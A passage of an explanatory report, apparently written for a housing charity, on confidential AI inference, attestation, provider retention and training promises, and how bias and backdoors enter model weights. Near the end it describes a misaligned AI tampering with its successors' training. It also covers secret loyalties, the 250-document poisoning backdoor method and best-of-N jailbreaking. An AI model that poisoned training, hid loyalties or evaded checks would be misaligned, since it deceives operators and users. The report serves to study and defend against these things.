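σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where σ is the signature that the chip makes with its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this hash and this nonce. Without the nonce, a host could save a good report and show it again after changing the software. Without the virtual machine's public key in the report, a relay could pass on a genuine report while decrypting the conversation itself.

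Suppose a technician adds a line of code to the serving software to save the tenant's questions. The measurement changes, so the tenant's software finds no matching reference value and doesn't send the question.

How much a match with the reference value shows depends on who vouches for that value. If the host publishes it and nobody else can inspect the software, a match shows only that the host is running the software it chose. If independent researchers have studied the program and found no code that saves questions, a match shows that their finding also applies to the machine about to answer the tenant.

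### Measuring the software, the weights and the prompt

If a report covers only the serving software, the host can still load different weights and the charity can still change the system prompt. The usual report covers what the chip measures at launch, but a model server may load a lot afterwards. Confidential AI notes that two applications on the same protected machine can therefore have identical reports even though they run different programs.

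A signed report covers the weights only if the measured software computes their hash and includes it. In Duddu and He's experiments, this took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the server had to do it only once, at startup. A compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so one report is enough to detect even the 8-bit copies that statistical tests often missed.

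Checking a model against a reference hash works best when the model is open-weight, because outsiders can compute the hash themselves. For a closed model, outsiders have only the hash that the developer chooses to publish. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) concludes that full attestation is impractical, and may be impossible, unless both the model and the software around it are open.

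The charity's system prompt is harder to cover because it normally arrives with each request, long after launch. Duddu and He solve this with a signed report for each answer. The protected machine hashes the system prompt, the user's input, the measurement of the model and the output together, and signs the result along with a nonce. If the charity publishes its prompt, the tenant's software can hash that text and compare the result with the hash in the report. A match would show that these weights produced this answer under this prompt, and that nobody edited the answer on its way back. The report also has to cover any other text the charity's software adds, such as its page on evictions.

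Meta attests its prompts but keeps them secret. It submits hashes of its models and system prompts to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. *Public Report* (2025), by the security consultancy NCC Group, also describes Cloudflare's role. The WhatsApp app rejects a server whose prompt is not in the log. The log makes it harder to give one user a special prompt without leaving a trace, and it shows when Meta registered a new one. It does not show a prompt's wording, so a prompt with an instruction like the one against recommending regulators in WhatsApp's help pages could pass every one of these checks.

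Shumailov and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for secret code that might also work for secret prompts. A model that both sides can inspect would read the private text inside the TEE and report only whether it breaks an agreed rule, such as a ban on prompts that stop users from learning about outside help. The researchers call this a soft guarantee because the model might misread the text.

### Flaws that an audit found in WhatsApp's system

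Attestation can succeed even when a system is insecure. The security company Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that an attacker could have exploited while the signed report still looked correct.

In one case, the system read a configuration file after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message to a secret server. The measurement also left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. A malicious host could have listed fake devices in those tables and used them to read protected memory.

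The WhatsApp app also accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's signed certificate. An attacker who had taken over a chip with old, vulnerable firmware could therefore have claimed that the firmware was up to date.

The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. WhatsApp users would have sent their messages to the fake server, believing it was a protected machine.

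Meta fixed these four problems. Across the whole audit, it resolved 16 issues before launch, partly addressed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws lay in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A charity choosing a host should therefore ask for an independent review of the attestation system as well as the signed reports.

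### Four services in use

Apple, Google and Meta use TEEs, or similar hardware, for AI features in their own products. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a protected service to businesses, so its service is the one a charity could most plausibly rent.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too complex for a phone or computer. Apple built the current models with technology behind Google's Gemini. The service originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google Cloud, where the service uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's devices accept only servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own software.

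Apple has also promised to publish all the programs that run on the Google Cloud version. Researchers will get tools for studying them and access to live machines in a research mode. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes similar tools for the original version, along with rewards for reporting flaws. The Google Cloud version was to gain its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so its first users had to rely on an incomplete set.

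Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs. The servers that receive requests use AMD's TEEs. The TPUs run on a separate hardened platform that Google considers comparable to a TEE. A user's device checks the server it connects to, and that server and the ones behind it check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to. Google designs the TPUs, writes the software, runs the data centers and holds the reference values, so cheating would take the cooperation of fewer companies than at Apple.

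NCC Group (2025) assigned ten consultants to an outside review of Google's system, for a total of 100 person-days. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that they found three problems in the attestation system and a timing flaw that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the timing flaw as low risk because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person.

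Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, among other tasks. Meta's paper does not name the model, but AI CERTs, a certification company, says it has been Muse Spark since May 2026. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but not the weights or prompts. WhatsApp users can also turn on a report, which is off by default, and export the signed attestation, the log's signatures and the messages that the system processed. Few users could interpret this file, but they could give it to someone who can. One optional feature sends text out of the protected machine. If the model runs a web search, it can send up to five queries of 100 characters each, in readable form, through Meta's ordinary servers.

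On September 16, 2026, Cohere added encryption to Model Vault, a service that runs Cohere's own models on machines reserved for one customer. The customer's software encrypts each request directly to the TEE, and an Intel service compares the machine's report with registered reference values. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the build process, the security policy and the programs inside the virtual machine as open source and open to audit. Kerner reported on launch day that Cohere was still planning to open its full serving software, so a customer should check which parts are available.

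Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens at startup or with every request. A Cohere director told him that every answer comes with an attestation report, but NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. The difference matters to the charity because a report made at startup cannot cover the prompt that produced a particular answer.

| Service | Model that runs | What outsiders can examine | Who checks the machine before a request |
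|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's models, partly based on Gemini technology | Programs, with research tools; promised for the Google Cloud version | The user's Apple device |
| Google Private AI Compute | Gemini | Hashes of programs; auditors see more | The user's device for the first server, Google's systems for the rest |
| Meta Private Processing | Muse Spark, according to AI CERTs | Programs, for eligible researchers; only hashes of weights and prompts | The WhatsApp app |
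| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted | Cohere's models | Programs and build process, according to Cohere | The customer's software, with Intel's service |

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA measured how much confidential mode slows its own B300 system, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Each GPU produced 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, depending on prompt length and how many requests ran at once. NVIDIA sells this hardware and chose the tests, but Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks in which the slowdown was also below 7%.

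Signing the reports adds very little time. Duddu and He measured an overhead of 0.02% to 0.18% when the chip signed them. The percentage is small partly because their system is slow, but in one of their tasks the added time was also only about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant. They reduced the overhead further by having the chip certify, just once, a key created inside the TEE, and then using that key to sign later reports.

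Alternatives to a TEE that avoid trusting a chip are far slower. Zero-knowledge proofs can take many minutes per answer, and one cryptographic method that hides the prompt from the host takes about five minutes per token, even for a model with only 7 billion parameters. Customers may not have to pay extra for a TEE. Cohere, for example, charges the same for Model Vault with or without one.

### Attacks by people who can touch the server

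A TEE protects well against an administrator who works through software, but much less well against someone who can open the machine. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have recently published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs. University researchers announced one of these attacks, TEE.fail, in October 2025. They obtained keys that can sign attestation reports, and said their equipment cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists physical attacks among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against, and Cohere describes such attacks as a remaining risk.

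These attacks are especially serious because a stolen signing key works away from the machine it came from. Someone who has the key could produce a valid report for an unprotected server, and the tenant's software would accept it. The host is well placed to carry out such an attack because it owns the machines and can open them. Even with attestation, the tenant therefore still relies on the host's physical security.

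Companies can make a stolen key less useful by listing which chips they accept. Meta publishes the identities of its authorized machines in the outside log, so a key from a chip bought elsewhere should fail the check. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. For components that could expose user data, it also requires evidence based on keys from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key would not be enough.

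### What the tenant still has to trust

Users must still trust the chip makers in all these designs. Meta leaves collusion with its hardware vendors out of its threat model. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from chip makers and cloud companies is closed source, so a customer can confirm the firmware's version but can't read its code. If Cohere's service runs on Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and confirms the report, although Cohere offers an optional way to check Intel's confirmation. Szabo judged such designs by whether cheating would require more than one party. Apple's two-vendor rule comes closest to meeting that test.

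The tenant also relies on whoever reviewed the software. NVIDIA warns that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious program supplied by the model's provider or an application that records its users' questions. Reviewers therefore need to read the source code and use a reproducible build to check that the program was compiled from it. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

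In the simplest arrangement, the charity's server verifies the host's TEE on the tenant's behalf before forwarding her question. This keeps the host from reading the question, but the charity's server still can, and the tenant has to trust that the charity did the check.

The charity could instead put its assistant and system prompt inside the TEE and have the tenant's browser encrypt her question directly to the TEE. Her browser would then verify the signed report itself, but it would do so using a script that the charity's server sends each time she opens the page. A dishonest charity, or an intruder on its server, could send a script that displays "Secure connection verified" without checking anything. The script could also copy her question before encrypting it. The server could send this script only to her, and a researcher who opened the page later would receive the correct one.

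An installed app is safer in this respect. Many people receive the same copy, and it stays the same between updates, so researchers can study it. The WhatsApp app, for example, contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions it will accept and the key for checking the log. However, Meta writes the app, so users still rely on the company whose servers the app checks.

The charity could publish a hash of its script, or ask another organization to provide an independent checking tool. A tenant with an eviction notice is unlikely to install such a tool. A technical volunteer from another organization could probably help her more by opening the page from different computers at unannounced times and checking the script and the report. These checks would expose a fault that affected everyone, but could easily miss an attack on one person.

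Even if every check succeeds, anyone watching the network may learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted messages. The host can also switch the machine off at any time.

### A model as go-between for two parties

With attested weights and prompts, two people who don't trust each other could both give secrets to the same model. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind start from a classic cryptography problem: two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs it will accept and the outputs it may give, such as only "first" or "second". Each then enters their wealth, and the model returns one of the two words.

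Cryptographers can already solve this problem without a model. A model is useful when the material is too unstructured for a fixed formula. In one example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the premises, but the tenant doesn't want the landlord watching the cameras. At the end of each day, a model examines the recordings and may answer only yes or no to whether the space is severely damaged.

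The proposal requires a model that keeps nothing from one use to the next and a system that controls what goes in and out. Both parties must be able to verify the model, the prompt and these limits. The model must also be good enough at the task for both parties to accept its answer. Shumailov and colleagues say that current technology only partly meets these conditions. They concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs.

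A one-word answer can still reveal a secret if someone asks often enough. Suppose the tenant in the example owes rent and wants to settle. She enters the most she could pay, her landlord enters the least he would accept, and the model outputs only whether a deal is possible. If her limit is a whole number of pounds below £1,024, the landlord can find it by asking ten times with different figures, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The model doesn't store earlier questions, so another part of the system has to count them and stop him.

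The model may also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of points, each point in one of three colors, and asked whether any two linked points shared a color. It was right only 35% of the time. It wrote a correct program for the task more often than that, which suggests leaving structured problems to ordinary code. That model is now old, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier called the idea of using AI in this role "still mostly science fiction" in March 2025. But he thought it reasonable for two parties to rely on a model that both had tested extensively in their own labs.

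Duddu and He built a working version in 2026, using three small open-weight models. In one experiment, one party supplied a document and others asked the model questions about it, which it was supposed to answer without revealing certain private details. Running the model inside a TEE did not prevent leaks through its answers. When questioners used prompts designed to extract the details, two of the three models revealed some in every answer, and the third did so in more than half of its answers.

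The researchers then trained the models to resist such prompts and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. The leak rate for the hostile prompts fell to 3% or less. Accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions dropped by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model. An answer that had taken two or three seconds now took 10 to 12, or about 40 if it needed rewriting.

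The true leak rate may be higher than reported, because the researchers used another copy of Qwen3-8B to judge whether an answer revealed a detail indirectly, and it may have missed the same leaks as the copy that did the filtering. A separate search for the exact words also found few leaks, but it would not catch a paraphrase. The system also needs a list of private details in advance, so the tenant would have to know before the conversation that subletting a room could hurt her case.

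## Judging promises about what happens to the conversation

Unless the host runs the model in protected hardware, nothing technical stops it from reading or keeping the tenant's conversation. If she mentions that she sublets a room, she has to rely on the host's promises about what happens to that sentence afterwards. Companies often sum up these promises with phrases like "your data is private", but a company can keep one promise and break another. For example, a host may never train on conversations but store them for years, or delete them after a day but let a contractor read them first.

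### Reading the terms

| What the tenant wants to know | Where the answer usually is | A gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What the company stores | Privacy notice or customer agreement | The promise covers the chat but not uploaded files or server logs |
| How long it keeps the data | Help page on retention | The stated period is a minimum, or flagged chats stay longer |
| Who may read it | Help page on human access | Contractors may read it too |
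| Whether it trains later models | Account settings or business terms | Opting out covers only new conversations |
| What happens under a court order | Exceptions to the deletion promise | A phrase such as "unless the law requires otherwise" |

If the tenant took her notice straight to ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms for individuals would apply. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, the Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default. She can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" under "Data controls" in the settings and still keep her chat history. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most other major chatbots also train on consumer conversations by default.

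OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out with the switch protects only new conversations. Even with the switch off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it. A tenant who clicks thumbs down on bad advice about her notice could therefore let OpenAI train on the notice itself, including her name and address.

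Opting out doesn't stop people from reading the conversation either. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, fix faults, and handle legal matters. They may also read it to improve the models, unless the user has opted out.

The charity's assistant falls under different terms because it reaches the model through an endpoint. By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers send or receive, though a customer can choose to share it. This default protects the tenant unless someone at the charity or its software supplier has changed a setting she cannot see.

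The tenant can't look up this protection in OpenAI's *Privacy Policy*, which most people would check, because the policy does not apply to content that the company processes for business customers. OpenAI's agreement with the charity governs that content, and she may never see that agreement.

The charity's privacy notice covers the copies on the charity's server. She needs both this notice and the host's terms, because a conversation exists for as long as any party keeps a copy. If the host deletes chats after 30 days and the charity keeps them for two years, her remark about subletting remains on record for two years. At 200 conversations a day, an intruder would find about 6,000 conversations at the host and 146,000 at the charity. A gateway may hold further copies under its own terms.

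Under UK data protection law, she can test the charity's notice by asking the charity for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The charity normally has a month to reply. If the copy includes a chat the charity had promised to delete, she knows it broke the promise, but she probably won't find out if the charity omits something.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Business customers with sensitive data often ask for zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider will not store prompts and answers after serving the request. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It began keeping all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. This also applied on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

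Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1 in 500 chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 63% chance of at least one success. A filter that examines one request at a time may not recognize the series. Anthropic also wants to detect espionage by governments and campaigns to extort money with stolen data.

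By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the period as "at least 30 days", so customers cannot rely on 30 days as an upper limit.

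The research firm Forrester told businesses in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrides existing zero-retention agreements and allows no opt-out. This is true of traffic to the new models, but a customer can still avoid the rule by using an older Claude model, which keeps its existing terms.

Customers who want both zero retention and Fable need separate workspaces. Anthropic applies retention to a whole workspace, which is one section of a customer's account, and does not offer zero retention in any workspace that can access Fable. If the charity turned on Fable in its only workspace, it would probably lose zero retention for its older models too. It could keep zero retention for those models by creating a second workspace for Fable.

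Many customers objected. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen reportedly restricted use of the models. Less than three months later, Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards when it launched Fable 5.1. The safeguards combine automated monitoring with an option to keep the logs in cloud storage the customer controls.

Anthropic's policy was more limited than press accounts made it sound. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests a complete reversal, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes a description of the system as giving customers "complete privacy". In late November, the 30-day rule was still the default for every model on Anthropic's list, including Fable 5.2, which had joined on November 9. While Anthropic introduced the new system in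 phases, it offered eligible customers zero retention for their own internal business applications, an arrangement it can change or withdraw.

If the charity holds the logs itself, it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic to store them safely, but it has to protect them, and a court can order it to hand them over. The temporary offer may not help, because an assistant on a public website is not clearly an internal application.

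### The New York Times case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Heffernan notes in *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* that a New York court told the company in May 2025 to keep its ChatGPT logs, even those that users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, though the users who had deleted their chats were not involved in the lawsuit.

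OpenAI had not necessarily deceived them. A promise to delete chats cannot override a court order, and such promises usually make an exception for legal duties, as Anthropic's does. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025.

How much a deletion promise protects the tenant therefore depends partly on when an order arrives. If the host deletes conversations after 30 days, it has to keep hers if the order arrives on day 10, but has already deleted them by day 40. The charity stores conversations for two years, so they are exposed to an order for about 24 times as long. The charity is also the more likely target, because a landlord in a dispute over the tenancy has more reason to seek records from a housing charity than from an AI company in another country.

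### Whether to keep logs

Anthropic's security argument is strongest for models that could help someone break into computer systems, because the victims would be people who had no say in the customer's contract. But Anthropic does not state in either policy how many attacks it caught only because it had logs, so outsiders can't judge how much keeping logs for 30 days improves safety.

Logs can also help the people whose conversations they record. If a charity's assistant wrongly tells tenants that their Section 21 notices are valid, the charity can use logs to find everyone who got that answer and contact those who left details. Without logs, it can only correct the system prompt and hope the tenants ask again. A tenant may also need a record of the advice if she complains about it, though she can save her own copy.

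However, anything a company stores can leak, and nobody can undo a leak. The headline of Barrett's article refers to AI agents that leaked ChatGPT users' images. Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, also have confidentiality duties that make it difficult to let another company hold their data for even a month. These customers are unlikely to be attackers, although a criminal could break into one of their accounts and use it.

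A provider can keep some information about conversations without keeping everything. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. A provider could also store only the number of flagged requests on each account. With this count, the provider could spot someone who kept triggering the filter with 500 variations of a request, but not a patient attacker whose requests each looked innocent.

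The charity can avoid most of this dilemma because housing questions don't require a model with Fable's abilities. It could use an older model with zero retention, if it qualifies, and keep its own logs for a few weeks so it can correct mistakes.

### Buckmaster's question

A company can delete a conversation and still keep a model trained on it. Users therefore need to find out separately whether the company trains on their conversations, and a dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 shows how hard that is.

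On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The problem has had a $1 million prize since 2000. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which are copies of the model working together. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

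Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been collaborating privately on closely related problems and had put their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

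OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that the company's researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication, or that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters the same, according to The Next Web. The company was less definite about training. It wrote that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

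To de-identify data, a company removes names and other details that point to a particular person. This would partly protect the tenant, because her landlord could not easily find her in what remained. It does little for a mathematician whose secret is an argument, because removing his name leaves the argument in the data.

The next evening OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had excluded recent prompts but not older ones. The pair's breakthrough in mid-August fell within the two months, but they had worked on the project for most of a year, and the second statement does not cover their earlier drafts. It also contains nothing that outsiders can check.

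Buckmaster could not settle the question himself, because he had no access to OpenAI's training data or its records of what it had filtered out, and OpenAI had not released the model. It was also unclear which promise applied to him. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* notes that he may have used Codex on either business or consumer terms. Under OpenAI's defaults, consumer terms would have allowed training unless he had switched it off, and business terms would have ruled it out.

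Comparing the two sets of proofs would not have answered his question either. OpenAI says they differ significantly. Its agents also solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their version had no outside force, while the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved did. This makes direct copying less likely, but a model can learn from a draft which approach is promising and then write a quite different proof.

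Similarities are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses an outside force, the same route the pair had chosen, but the official statement of the problem also includes that route, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version. OpenAI acknowledges that it began work after hearing a rumor, which it later connected to the pair. Some information about their work had therefore spread by word of mouth, which no privacy setting could have prevented.

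Notebookcheck describes a similar exchange with the mathematician Thom, who had spent months working on a problem in ChatGPT with a colleague. He asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether its system could access them while working on a proof. By his account, OpenAI's Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom now argues that the reply addressed only direct access. Anyone who asks such a question should therefore ask separately about access, training and de-identified data, and ask which dates each answer covers.

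The blogger Wu (2026) argues in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that the dispute proves the person whose work was at stake had no way to check whether it was stolen, though it does not prove that it was. The public evidence supports both claims.

### A promise that changed

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI withdrew a promise not to train on some users' conversations. These users were vetted security specialists with access to Daybreak Blue, which offers abilities that OpenAI restricts for everyone else. To use it, they had to turn on extra account protection, which automatically switched off training on their conversations. OpenAI emailed them that from November 29 it would train on Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts even if training was switched off (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*). OpenAI said it wanted to improve its safeguards against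 misuse.

These sessions can contain unfixed software flaws and clients' code. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not said whether it would filter out such flaws, how long it would keep the material or whether people would review it. After angry reactions, the company sent a second email promising a way to opt out, but at first gave no details. Business customers were exempt throughout, and zero-retention terms did not change.

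OpenAI gave about a month's notice, so a specialist who read the email could stop using the service in time. A tenant would not get such an email if the charity's terms with its host changed. The charity should save a dated copy of the terms it accepted and tell its users when those terms change.

### Planting unique phrases

A customer can test whether a developer trains on its conversations, without the developer's help, by planting a phrase that exists nowhere else and later checking whether a new model can complete it. The charity could type "The boiler code at Harrow Lane is 48213", with digits chosen at random, into a made-up conversation. When the developer releases its next model, the charity enters "The boiler code at Harrow Lane is". A model that was not trained on the sentence would produce the right five digits only about once in 100,000 tries. If the endpoint returns token probabilities,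 the charity may also detect weaker evidence of training, because the right digits may be unusually probable without being the model's most probable output.

A correct completion is strong evidence that the conversation reached the training data, provided the charity kept the phrase off the web and ran the check from a new account with memory and web search turned off. The result does not show who passed the conversation on, but the charity can narrow that down by sending one phrase straight to the host and a different one through its gateway.

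If the model fails to complete the phrase, that shows very little. Suppose the developer trains on 10% of conversations, and the model can complete 5% of the sentences that appeared only once in its training data. One planted phrase then has a 0.5% chance of turning up. If the charity initially thought there was a 50% chance that the developer trains on its chats, one failed test should lower that estimate only to 49.9%. With 200 phrases in separate conversations, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%. If all 200 failed, the estimate would fall to about 27%. The 10% and 5% rates are invented, and the charity has no way to learn the real ones.

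The developer may also have removed names and numbers before training, trained on summaries instead of the original text, or taught the model not to recite private details. It may be saving the conversations for a later model. In a case like Buckmaster's, the test would fail anyway, because the model was not available to the public and could have learned a method without memorizing a single sentence.

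Planted phrases can't detect storage or human reading. To check for human reading, a tester can plant a web address that nobody else knows and watch for visits. But automated scanners also open links, and a person can read the conversation without clicking.

The tenant can't wait months for the next model. She can leave her name, her address and the sublet room out of the conversation. The assistant doesn't need any of these to work out whether a Section 21 notice dated September 2026 is valid.

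## Judging what training put into the weights

The tenant can keep her own details out of a developer's training data, but the rest of that data still affects the answer she reads. Suppose the charity runs an open-weight model in a TEE, and the hash in the signed report matches the one the developer published. She then knows exactly which weights produced her answer, but not whether the model is biased toward landlords, because a biased model's hash would match too.

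### How behavior gets into the weights

Developers train a model in stages, and different people can influence each. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Most of the text comes from the web. The developer's staff decide which sites to include, data suppliers sell them collections of text, and anyone with a website can add more. If letting agents have published ten guides to eviction for every one by a tenants' organization, the model will probably pick up the agents' emphasis, though nobody intended this.

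Text written by other companies' models contributes too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as acknowledging that its base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages contained many answers those models had written. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally included such text in the last phase of pretraining.

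After pretraining, the developer trains the model to give answers people prefer. Human raters, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the main model to give answers that score highly.

This stage can magnify a small bias. Suppose raters compare answers that urge a tenant to settle with answers that urge her to dispute the notice, and they choose settling 55% of the time. In the usual formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Training that reaches its mathematical optimum multiplies the odds of the settling answer by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, a common value, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4,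 so a model that used to give both answers equally often would recommend settling 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but a mild preference among raters, or one sentence in their instructions, can still produce a strong tendency in the model.

Anyone who holds the weights can then fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often get these examples from contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, although researchers know less about how practical this would be. A host can also fine-tune an open-weight model before renting it to the charity, but the hash of the altered weights will no longer match the developer's.

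*AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with training. A hostile government could break into the developer's network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier. A disloyal employee already has access, but has only one person's permissions and expertise. A terrorist group would have to poison public data and hope that a developer collects it. The list also includes a misaligned AI, meaning a model with goals its developer did not intend, because it might work inside the systems that train its successors.

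Governments can also act openly, through the law. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes what China requires before a developer may offer a model to the public. The developer submits 2,000 test questions, and the model must either refuse or answer within state-approved limits on at least 90% of them. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. A developer could meet these requirements with filters around the model, but if it trains the behavior into the weights instead, everyone who downloads them gets that behavior too.

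### Slant, hidden loyalty and backdoors

Slants, hidden loyalties and backdoors each need a different check. A slant is a tendency to favor one side in ordinary answers. A model with a hidden loyalty secretly serves a particular person or organization. A backdoor is behavior that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

| Worry | In the tenant's case | When it appears | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|---|
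| Slant | The model reads unclear clauses the landlord's way | In everyday answers | Many matched questions |
| Hidden loyalty | The model protects one property company | When the model judges that the company's interests are at stake | A search of the training data, or tests by someone who suspects that company |
| Backdoor | The model calls any notice valid if it contains a certain reference code | Only when the code is present | Control over who can add training data |

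In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They argue that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty a developer admits to, such as one it writes into its published rules, but not with one designed to escape notice.

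In a summary of the same paper, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places such loyalties on two scales. The first is what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous assessment of its situation. The second is what the model then does, from a single fixed action to whatever the model predicts will help. A simple backdoor has a narrow trigger and a single fixed action.

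Real cases can be hard to classify. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description fits the complaints about Grok and Musk's posts. But Forethought counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally, and a model might pick up such a habit by accident.

### The 250-document experiment

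Someone who publishes text on the web controls only a tiny part of a large model's training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption.

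The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally got more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning.

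They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and regarded an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

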